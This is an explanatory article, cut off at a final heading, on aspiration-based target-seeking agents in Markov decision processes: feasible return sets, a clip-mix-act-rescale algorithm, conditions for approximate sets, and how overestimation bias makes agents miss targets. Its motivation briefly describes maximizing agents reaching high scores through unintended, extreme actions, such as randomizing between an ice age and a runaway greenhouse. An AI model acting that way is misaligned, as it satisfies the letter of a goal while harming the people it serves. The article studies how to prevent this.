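# Misjudged feasibility in target-seeking agents: errors in estimated return sets and the behaviour they cause

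## How an agent steers toward a target return

A target-seeking agent is an artificial agent that tries to bring a measured quantity to a stated level, like a household robot sent to buy about twenty apples. Most agents in reinforcement learning and automated planning instead try to make the quantity as large as possible, like a robot sent to buy as many apples as it can. The quantity can be anything a designer can measure, such as money spent, the temperature of a room or the amount of a drug given over a course of treatment.

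AI safety researchers began studying target-seeking agents because maximization works badly when the measure captures only part of what people want. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) note that policies can score very high in ways nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. Their work is part of SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Other researchers train neural networks on records of past behaviour and then give them a target score to reach. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a policy of this kind that a user can set to be cautious or aggressive, and tested it in a simulated clinic.

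Both kinds of agent need to know which totals they can still reach from their current state. In practice they only know this approximately, but the mechanism is easiest to follow if we assume they know it exactly.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Every step also brings a reward, the amount by which the metric changes during that step. Despite the name, nothing in the model implies that a higher reward is better. If the metric is the number of apples in the house, a reward of −2 means two fewer apples.

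An episode runs from a starting state to a terminal state, where the agent stops until it gets another task. The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. Dima and colleagues call the return the Total and each single reward the Delta. Some researchers study processes that run forever and give later rewards less weight, but a plain sum is enough for a task that ends, such as a shopping trip. To simplify the mathematics, we also assume that the agent can never return to a state it has left. A designer can ensure this by including the time in the state.

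A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, and may also depend on what the agent has memorized. The same policy can produce many different returns because chance affects what happens in the world and sometimes which actions the policy selects. The policy's expected return is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities.

The aspiration is the value, or set of values, that the agent's expected return must equal or fall within. If the target is 9, a maximizer ignores it and chooses the policy with the highest expected return. A satisficer needs an expected return of at least 9, so 12 or even 12,000 would also meet its goal. An agent with an aspiration of exactly 9 needs an expected return of 9, and a higher value misses the target just as a lower one does.

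An agent that meets its target only on average can miss by a lot in single episodes, as long as the misses cancel. This is often good enough for a repeated task. For example, a household that eats 21 apples a week and wants a reserve of 5 can set its aspiration before each weekly trip at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the current stock, so that each week's target corrects for the previous week's miss. An accurate average is less reassuring for a task that occurs only once.

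### Which returns are within reach

The feasible set of a state is the set of all expected returns that some policy can achieve from that state onward. Each action in the state has a feasible set too: the expected returns that remain achievable once the agent commits to that action. With one metric these sets are intervals, so the agent needs only their ends. Write Vmax(s) and Vmin(s) for the highest and lowest expected return from state s, and Qmax(s, a) and Qmin(s, a) for the highest and lowest when the agent starts with action a. In a terminal state both V values are zero. Everywhere else the following recursions hold, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, r is the reward on the way, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′:

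Qmax(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + Vmax(s′)]

Vmax(s) = the largest Qmax(s, a) among the available actions

Qmin(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + Vmin(s′)]

Vmin(s) = the smallest Qmin(s, a) among the available actions

The agent solves these Bellman equations backwards from the end of the episode. A target-seeking agent needs both pairs, while a maximizer needs only the first.

Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a sequence of posts written partly with colleagues, illustrates the calculation with a shopping trip. The agent starts at home and can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home empty-handed after closing time. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples, and then the episode ends. The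 calculation works backwards from the market, where the feasible interval is [3, 6]. Walking has the same interval. Public transport has [2, 4], which is two thirds of each endpoint. Staying at home yields 0, so the feasible interval at home is [0, 6].

Every value between the two ends is achievable, and a single coin toss proves it. The relative position of an aspiration E in the interval is

λ = (E − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin),

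which is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. With probability λ the agent follows the maximizing policy for the whole episode, and otherwise the minimizing one. The expected return is then exactly E.

Without randomization, the set of achievable expected returns can have gaps. In the shopping example, the five fixed plans give 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 apples, so none has an expected return of 4.5. The same limitation applies to Pei and colleagues' agent, which generates several candidate actions and executes the one whose estimated value is closest to the target, without mixing. They therefore count a target as feasible only if the value of some action matches it or comes arbitrarily close.

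### Several metrics at once

Many tasks involve more than one metric. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of oranges and apples, for at most one euro apiece. Here the return has three entries (oranges, apples and money), and the aspiration is a region in three-dimensional space.

The recursions carry over from numbers to sets. An action's feasible set is the probability-weighted sum of its successors' feasible sets, each shifted by the reward for reaching that successor. A state's feasible set then consists of all mixtures of points from its actions' sets. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, prove a recursion of this type for infinite-horizon discounted processes. They also found that if an achievable vector is chosen for each possible next state, there may be no single memoryless policy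 that achieves all of them. The recursion still holds because a policy that remembers which of these states it reached first can achieve them, and some memoryless policy then has the same expected vector from the starting state. A target-seeking agent similarly gives each next state its own target, which it has to remember.

For finite episodes, the feasible set is a convex polytope, a body with flat faces and finitely many corners. Dima and colleagues show that each corner is achieved by a policy that uses neither randomness nor memory. The feasible set is also a polytope for long-run average costs (*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, 2026) and for vectors that list one policy's return under several candidate models of the world (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). However, Main and Randour's *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited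 Ingredients* (2025) allows much more general ways of scoring an episode, some of which produce feasible sets that are not polytopes.

Their result on mixing holds very widely, as long as all expectations are finite. With d metrics, an agent can hit any achievable vector exactly by choosing at random among at most d + 1 deterministic policies. In their example, a commuter during a rail strike wants to reach work within 40 time units with a probability above 90%, and to need fewer than 27 units on average. No fixed plan meets both targets, but a random choice between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

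A feasible set can be a polytope with a great many corners, and storing and combining such polytopes for every state and action would take an agent too long. Dima and colleagues, in a paper they slightly corrected in 2025, therefore replace each feasible set with a reference simplex. They choose d + 1 reference policies, compute the expected return vector of each, and take the simplex that these points span, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Every point in the simplex can be achieved by mixing the reference policies, so the simplex lies inside the true feasible set.

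The simplex is useful only if it overlaps the aspiration. To find suitable policies, the algorithm starts from a feasible point in the aspiration and tries policies one at a time, aiming each at a side of the point that the earlier ones left open, until d + 1 of them surround it. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long this takes, but in 1,000 simulated environments for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the average number of tries stayed below 2d + 1. With a single metric, two policies are enough. If these are the maximizing and minimizing policies, the simplex is the whole feasible interval.

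### Clip, mix, act, rescale

The coin toss between the maximizing and the minimizing policy already meets any feasible aspiration, but it would be a dreadful way to run anything important. An agent with the task of bringing global mean temperature back to its pre-industrial level could satisfy the letter of the instruction by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Heitzig, together with Simon Dima and Simon Fischer, set out an algorithm that works toward the aspiration in smaller steps. In a state s with aspiration E, the agent does the following:

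1. For each action a, it clips E to the action's feasible interval, which means that it takes the point of [Qmin(s, a), Qmax(s, a)] nearest to E. Call this point the action's aspiration, E(a).
2. It picks an under-achieving action a⁻, with E(a⁻) at or below E, and an over-achieving action a⁺, with E(a⁺) at or above E.
3. It computes p = (E − E(a⁻)) / (E(a⁺) − E(a⁻)), then chooses a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ otherwise. If the two action aspirations coincide, any probability will do.
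4. It carries out the chosen action a and observes the next state s′.
5. It rescales. It computes the relative position λ of E(a) in the interval from Qmin(s, a) to Qmax(s, a), and gives the next state the aspiration at the same relative position in that state's interval, Vmin(s′) + λ × (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)).

In the second step, the agent is free to choose any adequate action, and the designers suggest using this freedom for safety. For example, the agent could prefer actions with few side effects, or pick at random among the adequate ones, because the designers think a random action is unlikely to be unusually harmful.

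Suppose the aspiration for the shopping trip is 2.5 apples. Clipping raises the aspiration for walking to 3, the bottom of its interval, and lowers the aspiration for staying at home to 0. The aspiration for public transport stays at 2.5, which lies inside its interval of [2, 4].

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It then walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6, arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack. Otherwise it stays at home. Its average return is 2.5. Because clipping put walking's aspiration at the bottom of its interval, the agent behaves exactly like a minimizer once it has set out. Clipping to the top of an interval would have made it behave like a maximizer.

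If the agent picks public transport instead of walking, p is 1 and it travels for certain. The relative position of 2.5 in [2, 4] is 1/4. If the agent reaches the market, its new aspiration is 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75, which it meets by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market with probability 2/3, its expected return from home is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The agent aims higher at the market than it did at home because successful trips have to make up for those where it never arrives.

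The agent clips in the first step instead of rescaling because rescaling there can make the total return vary unnecessarily. Consider an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one apple in total. With clipping, the aspiration stays at 1 after either action on the first day, and the agent ends up with exactly one apple. With rescaling, the aspiration would become 0.5 after buying nothing and 1.5 after buying one apple, so the agent would choose between the two actions with equal probability on each day. It would still average one apple, but half the time it would finish with none or two.

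The guarantee that goes with this algorithm has two premises. If the agent's model of the world is correct, and if the initial aspiration lies in the feasible interval of the starting state, then the expected return equals the aspiration exactly. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, as the recursions do. Suppose the agent already meets every feasible aspiration in all later states. After choosing action a it will then collect, on average over the next states,

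Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + Vmin(s′) + λ × (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′))],

and by the recursions this is Qmin(s, a) + λ × (Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)), which is E(a) by the definition of λ. The mixing probability in turn makes the average of E(a⁻) and E(a⁺) equal to E. So the agent also meets its aspiration in state s, and the argument moves one step back.

The argument uses each of its premises. The recursions link an action's interval to the intervals of the states that follow, and the sum collapses only if the real probabilities and rewards match those used to compute the intervals. Feasibility ensures that a suitable pair of actions exists for the second step. If E lies above everything the agent can reach, every action under-achieves.

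### Two ways to pass the aspiration on

These five steps use only expected rewards, which enter through the ends of the action intervals, and not the reward the agent actually received. This is the rescaling update. Many people find it odd at first, because a person with a target would keep a tally. Someone who needs 10 and has just received 4 needs 6 more. The subtraction update, which some sources call a hard update, formalizes this tally by setting the next aspiration to the old one minus the reward received.

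An agent that keeps a tally, subtracting each reward it receives from its aspiration, can miss its target even when it knows the reward distribution perfectly. In a small published example, the agent starts with an aspiration of 10, and its first action leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. In the first, it receives 15, which leaves an aspiration of −5. It cannot lower the total from there, so the episode ends at 15. In the second, it receives 1, its aspiration becomes 9, and it collects 9 more to finish at 10. The expected return is therefore 12.5 instead of 10.

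All the estimates here were correct. To average 10, the agent would have to finish at 5 in the second outcome, collecting 4 there instead of 9. Subtraction cannot produce this target because it computes each outcome's new aspiration from that outcome's reward alone. The rescaling update sets the targets for all possible next states from one common λ, so a surplus in one branch can offset a deficit in another, as long as the original aspiration was feasible.

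The shopping trip shows the same failure in the other direction. An agent that takes public transport with an aspiration of 2.5 has received no apples when it reaches the market, so under subtraction its aspiration is still 2.5. The nearest feasible value there is 3, so it buys one pack. Since it reaches the market only two times in three, it averages 2 apples, half an apple short of its aspiration.

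Subtraction has the advantage of using the reward actually received, whereas rescaling relies on calculated intervals on both sides of the step. The two updates differ only when the environment involves chance or the estimates contain errors. In a deterministic environment with correct intervals, an action's interval is the next state's interval shifted by the reward, so rescaling amounts to subtracting that reward.

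### The harvest task

The harvest task is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand, that involves no chance, so we can study estimation error alone. In each of six rounds, an agent chooses an effort x, any number from 0 to 3, and the true yield is two thirds of x. The return is the total harvest. Full effort yields 2 per round, so the true feasible interval is [0, 2k] with k rounds left, or [0, 12] at the start.

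Suppose the aspiration is 9. Clipping changes nothing in the first round, because 9 stays within reach whatever the agent does. Even if it makes no effort, the remaining five rounds can yield 10. The basic algorithm would therefore accept any effort, so the example needs a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule is to spread the work evenly. The agent chooses an effort of x = 3λ, where 3 is the maximum effort and λ is the aspiration's relative position in the feasible interval. An aspiration of 9 in [0, 12] gives λ = 0.75, an effort of 2.25 and a yield of 1.5.

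| Round | Feasible interval | Aspiration | λ | Effort | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 12] | 9 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | [0, 10] | 7.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | [0, 8] | 6 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | [0, 6] | 4.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 5 | [0, 4] | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 6 | [0, 2] | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

The aspiration column is the same under both updates. After the first round, subtraction gives 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, and rescaling gives three quarters of 10, also 7.5. Six yields of 1.5 add up to the target of 9, so the agent never needs full effort.

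The task has a little slack. An agent that idles through the first round can still reach the target of 9 with an effort of 2.7 in each of the other five. After two idle rounds it can no longer reach the target, since four rounds at full effort yield only 8.

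## Which approximate sets keep the guarantee and which break it

The harvest agent met its target of 9 because it had the correct feasible interval for the total yield over six rounds, [0, 12]. If it had estimated the yield from an effort of x as x instead of two thirds of x, its interval would have been [0, 18]. This is an outer approximation, an estimated feasible set that contains the true one and also includes unreachable returns. If it had estimated the yield as a third of x, its interval would have been [0, 6]. This is an inner approximation, which lies inside the true set and leaves out some reachable returns. An estimate of [2, 14] is neither, because it leaves out reachable returns below 2 and includes unreachable ones above 12.

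Suppose apples cost one euro each and the agent can buy up to six. If we plot apples on the horizontal axis and euros spent on the vertical axis, the true feasible set is a line from (0, 0) to (6, 6). An agent that works out the range of each metric separately gets both ranges right, but together they form a square. The square is an outer approximation, so it contains the whole line, but it also includes infeasible points such as (6, 0), where the agent gets six apples without spending anything.

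More often the true set is a polygon. The expected returns of a few policies then span an inner approximation, such as a reference simplex. To get an outer approximation, we choose a weight for each metric and compute the highest weighted sum that any policy can achieve. No achievable point lies beyond the line where the weighted sum has this value, so a few such lines enclose the polygon. The policy with the highest sum also adds a point to the inner approximation. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) describes a "sandwich algorithm" that refines the approximation in this way, one weighting at a time. We cannot tell from an inner approximation alone how much of the true set is missing, so *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (2019) adds outer approximations to a step-by-step calculation.

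### Three conditions

An agent can meet its aspiration without knowing the exact feasible sets. Write V̂(s) and Q̂(s, a) for the estimated sets of a state and an action. The guarantee survives if the following conditions hold:

- **A.** In every non-terminal state s, each point of V̂(s) is a mixture of points from the sets Q̂(s, a) of the available actions.
- **B.** Each point of Q̂(s, a) equals Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + v(s′)], where each v(s′) is some point of V̂(s′). In other words, it is the true expected gain of the step plus an average of points from the next states' estimated sets.
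- **C.** In every terminal state, V̂(s) contains only 0.

The probabilities and rewards in condition B are those of the real environment, not those in the agent's model.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, as it did for exact sets. It shows that for every point of V̂(s), some policy has exactly this expected return from s. In a terminal state the only point is 0, which is what the agent gets there. Now take an earlier state s, and suppose the claim holds for all later states. By condition B, any point q of Q̂(s, a) is the expected gain of action a plus an average of points v(s′). The agent can achieve v(s′) from whichever state s′ it reaches, so if it takes action a and adopts v(s′) as its new aspiration, its expected return is q. By condition A, any point of V̂(s) is a mixture of such points, so the agent can achieve it by drawing one of them with the right probabilities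 and pursuing it. The claim therefore holds for s, and by induction for every state.

Every point in the estimated sets is therefore the expected return of a real policy, so the estimated sets lie inside the true ones. The true sets also satisfy A to C, so they are the largest sets that do. The agent can leave returns out of its sets without losing the guarantee for the rest. It could even keep a single return for each state, that of one fixed policy, but it could then accept only one aspiration.

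Dima and colleagues write conditions A and B as set inclusions, so they can replace the true sets with reference simplices. If the agent takes action a and then follows one of the reference policies, its expected return is the expected gain of a plus that policy's expected return from the next state, so the corners satisfy condition B. Any other point of the simplex is a weighted average of the corners, and the agent assigns each next state the point with the same weights on that state's corners. With one metric, this is the rescaling update. This argument holds only if the corners are exact. Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could approximate them in more complex environments, but a simplex with misjudged corners may contain points outside the true set.

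Without condition C, the agent could put off its target indefinitely. Suppose no action brings any reward, but the agent estimates that it can get exactly 5 from every state. Conditions A and B hold, because 5 equals the 0 it gets now plus the 5 it still expects. In a task that ends, this estimate fails condition C at the last step.

Discounting can take over this role in an endless process. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the value functions of real policies form the largest set that their recursion leaves unchanged. Their proof takes any element of a set left unchanged by the recursion, splits it into a rule for the first step and another element of the set for the remaining steps, and then repeats the split on that element. The remaining part lies further in the future after each split, and because all values are bounded, discounting shrinks it toward zero. The proof needs only that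 each element can be split this way, which A and B provide in a finite episode.

### Why it is not enough to stay inside the true set

The same proof shows that estimated sets containing an unreachable point must violate A, B or C somewhere. The agent that overestimates its yields violates B. With k rounds left, it estimates the state's interval as [0, 3k] and the interval of an effort x as [x, x + 3(k − 1)]. The action intervals together cover the state's interval, and the final interval is {0}, so A and C hold. But the true gain is only 2x/3, so the gain plus any point in the next state's interval is at most 2x/3 + 3(k − 1). The top x/3 of each action's interval is therefore out of reach, even if we accept the agent's estimate for the next state.

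An estimate can also violate condition B while lying entirely inside the true set. An agent that expects a yield of x/3 estimates the interval for full effort in the first round as [1, 6]. Adding the true gain of 2 to the next state's estimated interval of [0, 5] gives [2, 7], so the agent cannot correctly pass on an aspiration between 1 and 2. The table shows what happens to an aspiration of 3 under the rescaling update. In each case the agent's effort is λ times the highest effort allowed.

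| Yield the agent expects | Effort allowed | Estimated interval | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x/3 (correct) | 0 to 3 | [0, 12] | 3 |
| x | 0 to 3 | [0, 18] | 2 |
| x/3 | 0 to 3 | [0, 6] | 6 |
| 2x/3 (correct) | 0 to 1.5 | [0, 6] | 3 |

The last two agents have the same estimated interval, and it stays the same for both in every later round. One has a correct model and never uses more than half of the possible effort. Its intervals satisfy all three conditions, and it meets its aspiration. The other underestimates its yields and collects twice what it should. We cannot tell them apart by comparing their state intervals with the true ones.

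Control theorists face a similar problem in keeping a system within limits, such as the water in a tank between two marks. They look for a controlled invariant set, which *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes as a set in which some controller can keep the system forever if it starts there. Any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so there is a largest one that contains all the others. A target-seeking agent must likewise keep its aspiration within the estimated sets as it moves from state to state. However, its successor aspirations need only balance on average, whereas a robust controller must cope with every possible disturbance.

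*Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) explains two ways to approximate the largest controlled invariant set. Both repeatedly compute the states from which a controller can steer the system into a given set in one step. Starting from all permitted states produces outer approximations that shrink toward the largest set, while starting from a small controlled invariant set produces inner approximations that grow toward it. The choice matters if the calculation has to stop early. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) points out that the growing sets are controlled invariant at every stage, while the shrinking ones may not be until the calculation is complete. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) notes that if a set is not controlled invariant, we cannot derive a controller from it that keeps the system within its limits.

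The same reasoning applies to feasible sets. An agent that starts from the exact returns of a few real policies and enlarges its sets by applying the true recursions can stop at any stage, and its sets will still satisfy A to C. If it starts from overestimates and trims them, it has no such assurance before it finishes.

### From local errors to a missed target

Conditions A to C ensure that suitable aspirations exist for the next states, but the agent still has to find them. Suppose an action brings no reward and always leads to a state with the interval [2, 10], while the agent estimates the action's own interval at [3, 4]. Condition B holds, since 3 and 4 both lie in [2, 10]. But an aspiration of 3 is at the bottom of the action's estimated interval, so the rescaling update moves it to 2, the bottom of the next state's interval.

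Rescaling works if each action's lower bound equals the true expected gain plus the average of the next states' lower bounds, and the same holds for the upper bounds. Dumas (2023) proved this for a single metric in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, a report on an internship with Heitzig. The states' bounds need not come from the minimizing and maximizing policies, and Dumas suggested using this freedom to choose more moderate policies as safety bounds.

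When the ends do not match, we can measure the mismatch. Write V̂min, V̂max, Q̂min and Q̂max for the ends of the estimated intervals. The local residuals of an action are

δmin(s, a) = Q̂min(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + V̂min(s′)]

δmax(s, a) = Q̂max(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + V̂max(s′)]

A positive residual means the agent expects more from the action than the sum of the true gain and its own estimates for the next states. We can measure the residual without knowing the true feasible sets by trying the action many times and averaging the results.

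Now consider an agent that has chosen action a, with the action's aspiration E(a) at relative position λ in the estimated interval. By the definition of λ,

E(a) = (1 − λ) × Q̂min(s, a) + λ × Q̂max(s, a).

The rescaling update gives the next state the aspiration

E(s′) = (1 − λ) × V̂min(s′) + λ × V̂max(s′).

If we subtract the expected gain and the average next aspiration from E(a), we get

E(a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + E(s′)] = (1 − λ) × δmin(s, a) + λ × δmax(s, a).

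The right-hand side is the amount that the agent neither collects in this step nor passes on to the next state. It is zero when the intervals are correct.

The choice between actions adds no further error as long as the state's aspiration lies between the lowest and the highest end of the action intervals, because the agent can then mix two actions so that their aspirations average to it. We can therefore add up the losses over the whole episode. At the end the aspiration is 0 by condition C, which leaves

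expected return = initial aspiration − expected sum over all steps of [(1 − λ) × δmin + λ × δmax].

If a state's aspiration lies outside all the action intervals, the agent has to clip it, and the amount clipped adds to the error. This cannot happen if the agent always takes V̂min and V̂max directly from the lowest and highest action values, as Dumas's original rescaling algorithm does. Condition A then holds automatically.

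The identity also shows that when an agent aims near the bottom of its intervals, errors in their upper ends matter little, because λ is small. Residuals of opposite sign can cancel. In the worst case they all have the same sign, but the weighted average (1 − λ) × δmin + λ × δmax still cannot exceed the larger residual in size. So if an episode has at most T steps and no residual exceeds ε in either direction, the expected return differs from the aspiration by at most Tε.

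We can check this on the harvest agent that expects a yield of x and has an aspiration of 9. The aspiration's relative position in the interval [0, 18] is λ = 0.5, so the agent chooses an effort of 1.5. It expects a yield of 1.5 and gets 1, which makes both residuals 0.5. Rescaling keeps λ at 0.5, so the same happens in all six rounds. The identity gives a return of 9 − 6 × 0.5 = 6, which matches the sum of six yields of 1.

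The bound is exact when ε = 0.5. But a designer who does not know in advance which efforts the agent will choose must allow for full effort, where the residual is 1. The bound is then 6, twice the actual miss, so it is a rather crude basis for a safety margin.

A maximizer with the same faulty model would expect 18 and get 12, but it would still choose the best policy, because full effort is best under either yield. *aspiration based q learning*, a post about the same internship, explains that a maximizer needs estimates that identify the best action, while an agent that rescales its aspiration needs numerically accurate estimates.

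The subtraction update handles the same error differently. If the agent never clips, its remaining aspiration at the end of an episode is the initial aspiration minus the return. In the harvest task, the agent that expects a yield of x notices after the first round that it still needs 8, not 7.5, and it increases its effort each round. It finishes with a return of about 8 and an unmet aspiration of about 1. Under rescaling, the agent misses by 3 but still finishes with an aspiration of 0, so the miss can't be detected from its final aspiration.

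Dumas's experiments with neural networks suggest the same thing. Dumas first trained two networks to supply the lower and upper bounds, then compared subtraction, rescaling and blends of the two in a repeated choice between noisy payoffs and in a small simulated boat race. After 100,000 training steps, the policies behind the bounds had settled, but the value estimates were still too low. Training for a million steps made no difference to the subtraction agents, but the rescaling agents caught up with them. The method did poorly in a third environment, an empty room that the agent had to cross. Dumas suspected that the two networks had learned from different parts of the room, one from a corner and the other from the path to the exit, but did not test this.

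## Overestimated reach: how a shortfall builds up and ends in extreme actions

An agent that learns its feasible intervals from experience tends to make them too wide, even if its estimate for each action is right on average. It sets the top of a state's interval to the highest of its estimates for the available actions. This is never lower than its estimate for the action that is really best, and that estimate is right on average, so the top is too high on average unless the best action always has the highest estimate. Researchers call this error maximization bias. Taking the lowest estimate puts the bottom of the interval too low for the same reason.

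### Noisy estimates

Suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The true interval is the single point 0. But the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54 and the lowest about −1.54, so the agent's estimated interval is about 3.1 wide on average.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options of equal value. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

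The bias is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, the decision maker will nearly always pick it, and its estimate is unbiased. The bias also shrinks if the options share their errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, this falls to 50% and the bias vanishes.

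Many agents learn their values by Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took toward the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced some of the method's failures to this maximum. They assumed n equally good actions whose value estimates have errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. Without discounting, each update is too high by ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.82ε for ten actions. They expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small in games with few good moves. In their simulated robot task, no true value could exceed 1, the reward for reaching the goal, but one type of neural network often learned values 10 or more above the correct ones.

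The errors can arise even when rewards are not random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers a state with m equally good actions, where the errors in the estimated values sum to zero but are not all zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this is a third. The paper also fits a curve to the values of each of ten equally good actions, using exact values at a different selection of states for each action. Even so, the highest of the ten curves lies above the true value almost everywhere.

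These errors build up over an episode because the agent computes earlier values from later ones. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, overestimated targets lead to overestimated updates, which lead to more overestimated targets. If every state in a six-step task has ten equally good actions and each step adds new errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top of the first interval is about 6 × 1.54 = 9.2 too high and the bottom is about 9.2 too low.

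More experience reduces overestimation, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) analyses a simple task with k equally good actions and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of σ. It proves that after n episodes of Q-learning, the average overestimation is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Each action gets about n/k trials, so its average reward has an error of about σ√(k/n), and taking the maximum over k actions contributes the factor √(log k). To halve the bound, the agent needs four times as many episodes.

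In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a task with a single state and up to 80 actions. Each action brings a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the true value of the state is 0. They compared Q-learning with Double Q-learning, which chooses the best action using one set of estimates and values it using another.

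| Number of actions | Value learned by Q-learning | Value learned by Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.64 | −27.37 |
| 40 | 32.84 | −40.23 |
| 60 | 36.72 | −48.87 |
| 80 | 39.60 | −53.48 |

The numbers are this large partly because the state leads back to itself and the discount factor is 0.95, so a constant error of 1 per step would add up to 20. Double Q-learning underestimates instead. van Hasselt had already explained in *Double Q-learning* that this can happen because the first set of estimates sometimes selects an inferior action, and the second set then estimates that action's value without bias, which gives less than the value of the best action. Li and colleagues propose a compromise: the first set selects the K actions with the highest estimates, and the second set's highest value among those is used. K = 6 brought the estimate to −0.62 with 80 actions but to 8.12 with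 40, so a designer has to tune K to the task. In this experiment, the estimates could be checked against a known correct answer.

The bias also persists in larger systems. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested Double DQN, a neural-network version of Double Q-learning, on 57 Atari video games. It overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN's second set of estimates is an older copy of the first, so the two share most of their errors. Training two sets instead reduced the overestimation in 42 games but did not remove it. When each set had its own network, the method often underestimated.

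They also found that less overestimation does not always mean higher scores. A maximizer only needs to rank its actions correctly, so high scores are weak evidence that the same values would work for a target-seeking agent. Overestimation is also not universal. Dumas's networks, for example, produced underestimates.

When the estimated interval is too wide at both ends, the agent's average return moves toward the middle. Suppose the true interval is [0, 12] and the agent estimates it at [−2, 14]. We assume that the agent has found the right maximizing and minimizing policies and misjudged only their returns, and that it chooses between them at random. An aspiration of 9 lies 11/16 of the way up the estimated interval, so the agent maximizes with probability 11/16 and gets 8.25 on average. With an aspiration of 3 it averages 3.75, and with an aspiration of 6 it averages exactly 6 because the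 two errors cancel.

### Separate ranges for separate metrics

An agent with several metrics can overestimate its reach even if it estimates the range of each one correctly. For example, an agent with an hour to pick fruit can pick up to one kilogram of apples or one kilogram of oranges, divide the hour between them, or stop early. Its true feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the agent learns each range separately and assumes that every combination is possible, its estimated set is a square. Half of that square is unreachable, including the corner (1, 1), where the agent would pick a full kilogram of each fruit.

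The share of the box that is reachable falls quickly as we add metrics. With d kinds of fruit, the true set is a simplex whose d + 1 corners are the origin and one full kilogram of each kind. To find its volume, fix the amount t of the last fruit. The rest of the hour leaves a simplex with one dimension fewer, shrunk by the factor 1 − t in each direction, so its volume shrinks by (1 − t)^(d−1). Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

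volume in d dimensions = (volume in d − 1 dimensions) / d,

and therefore 1/d! in total. The agent can reach a sixth of the box with three metrics, 1/120 with five, and about one part in 3.6 million with ten.

More training data cannot correct this, because the ranges are already exact. The agent lacks information about how the metrics trade off against each other, which it could get by estimating the returns of whole policies as vectors.

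The mistake can also stay hidden until late in the episode. Suppose an agent has six rounds, can pick one apple or one orange in each, and wants four of both. This would take eight rounds, but the agent accepts the task because it checks each fruit separately, and four is within the range of 0 to 6 for both. It may pick apples in the first two rounds and oranges in the next two. After each of these rounds, the number it still needs of each fruit is no larger than the number of rounds left. With two rounds left, it needs two apples and two oranges. Whichever fruit it picks next, it will then need two of the other with only one round left, which is the first time a number falls out of range. The agent finishes two pieces short.

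The choice of update makes no difference here, since nothing is random and each range is exact.

### The harvest task with an inflated yield

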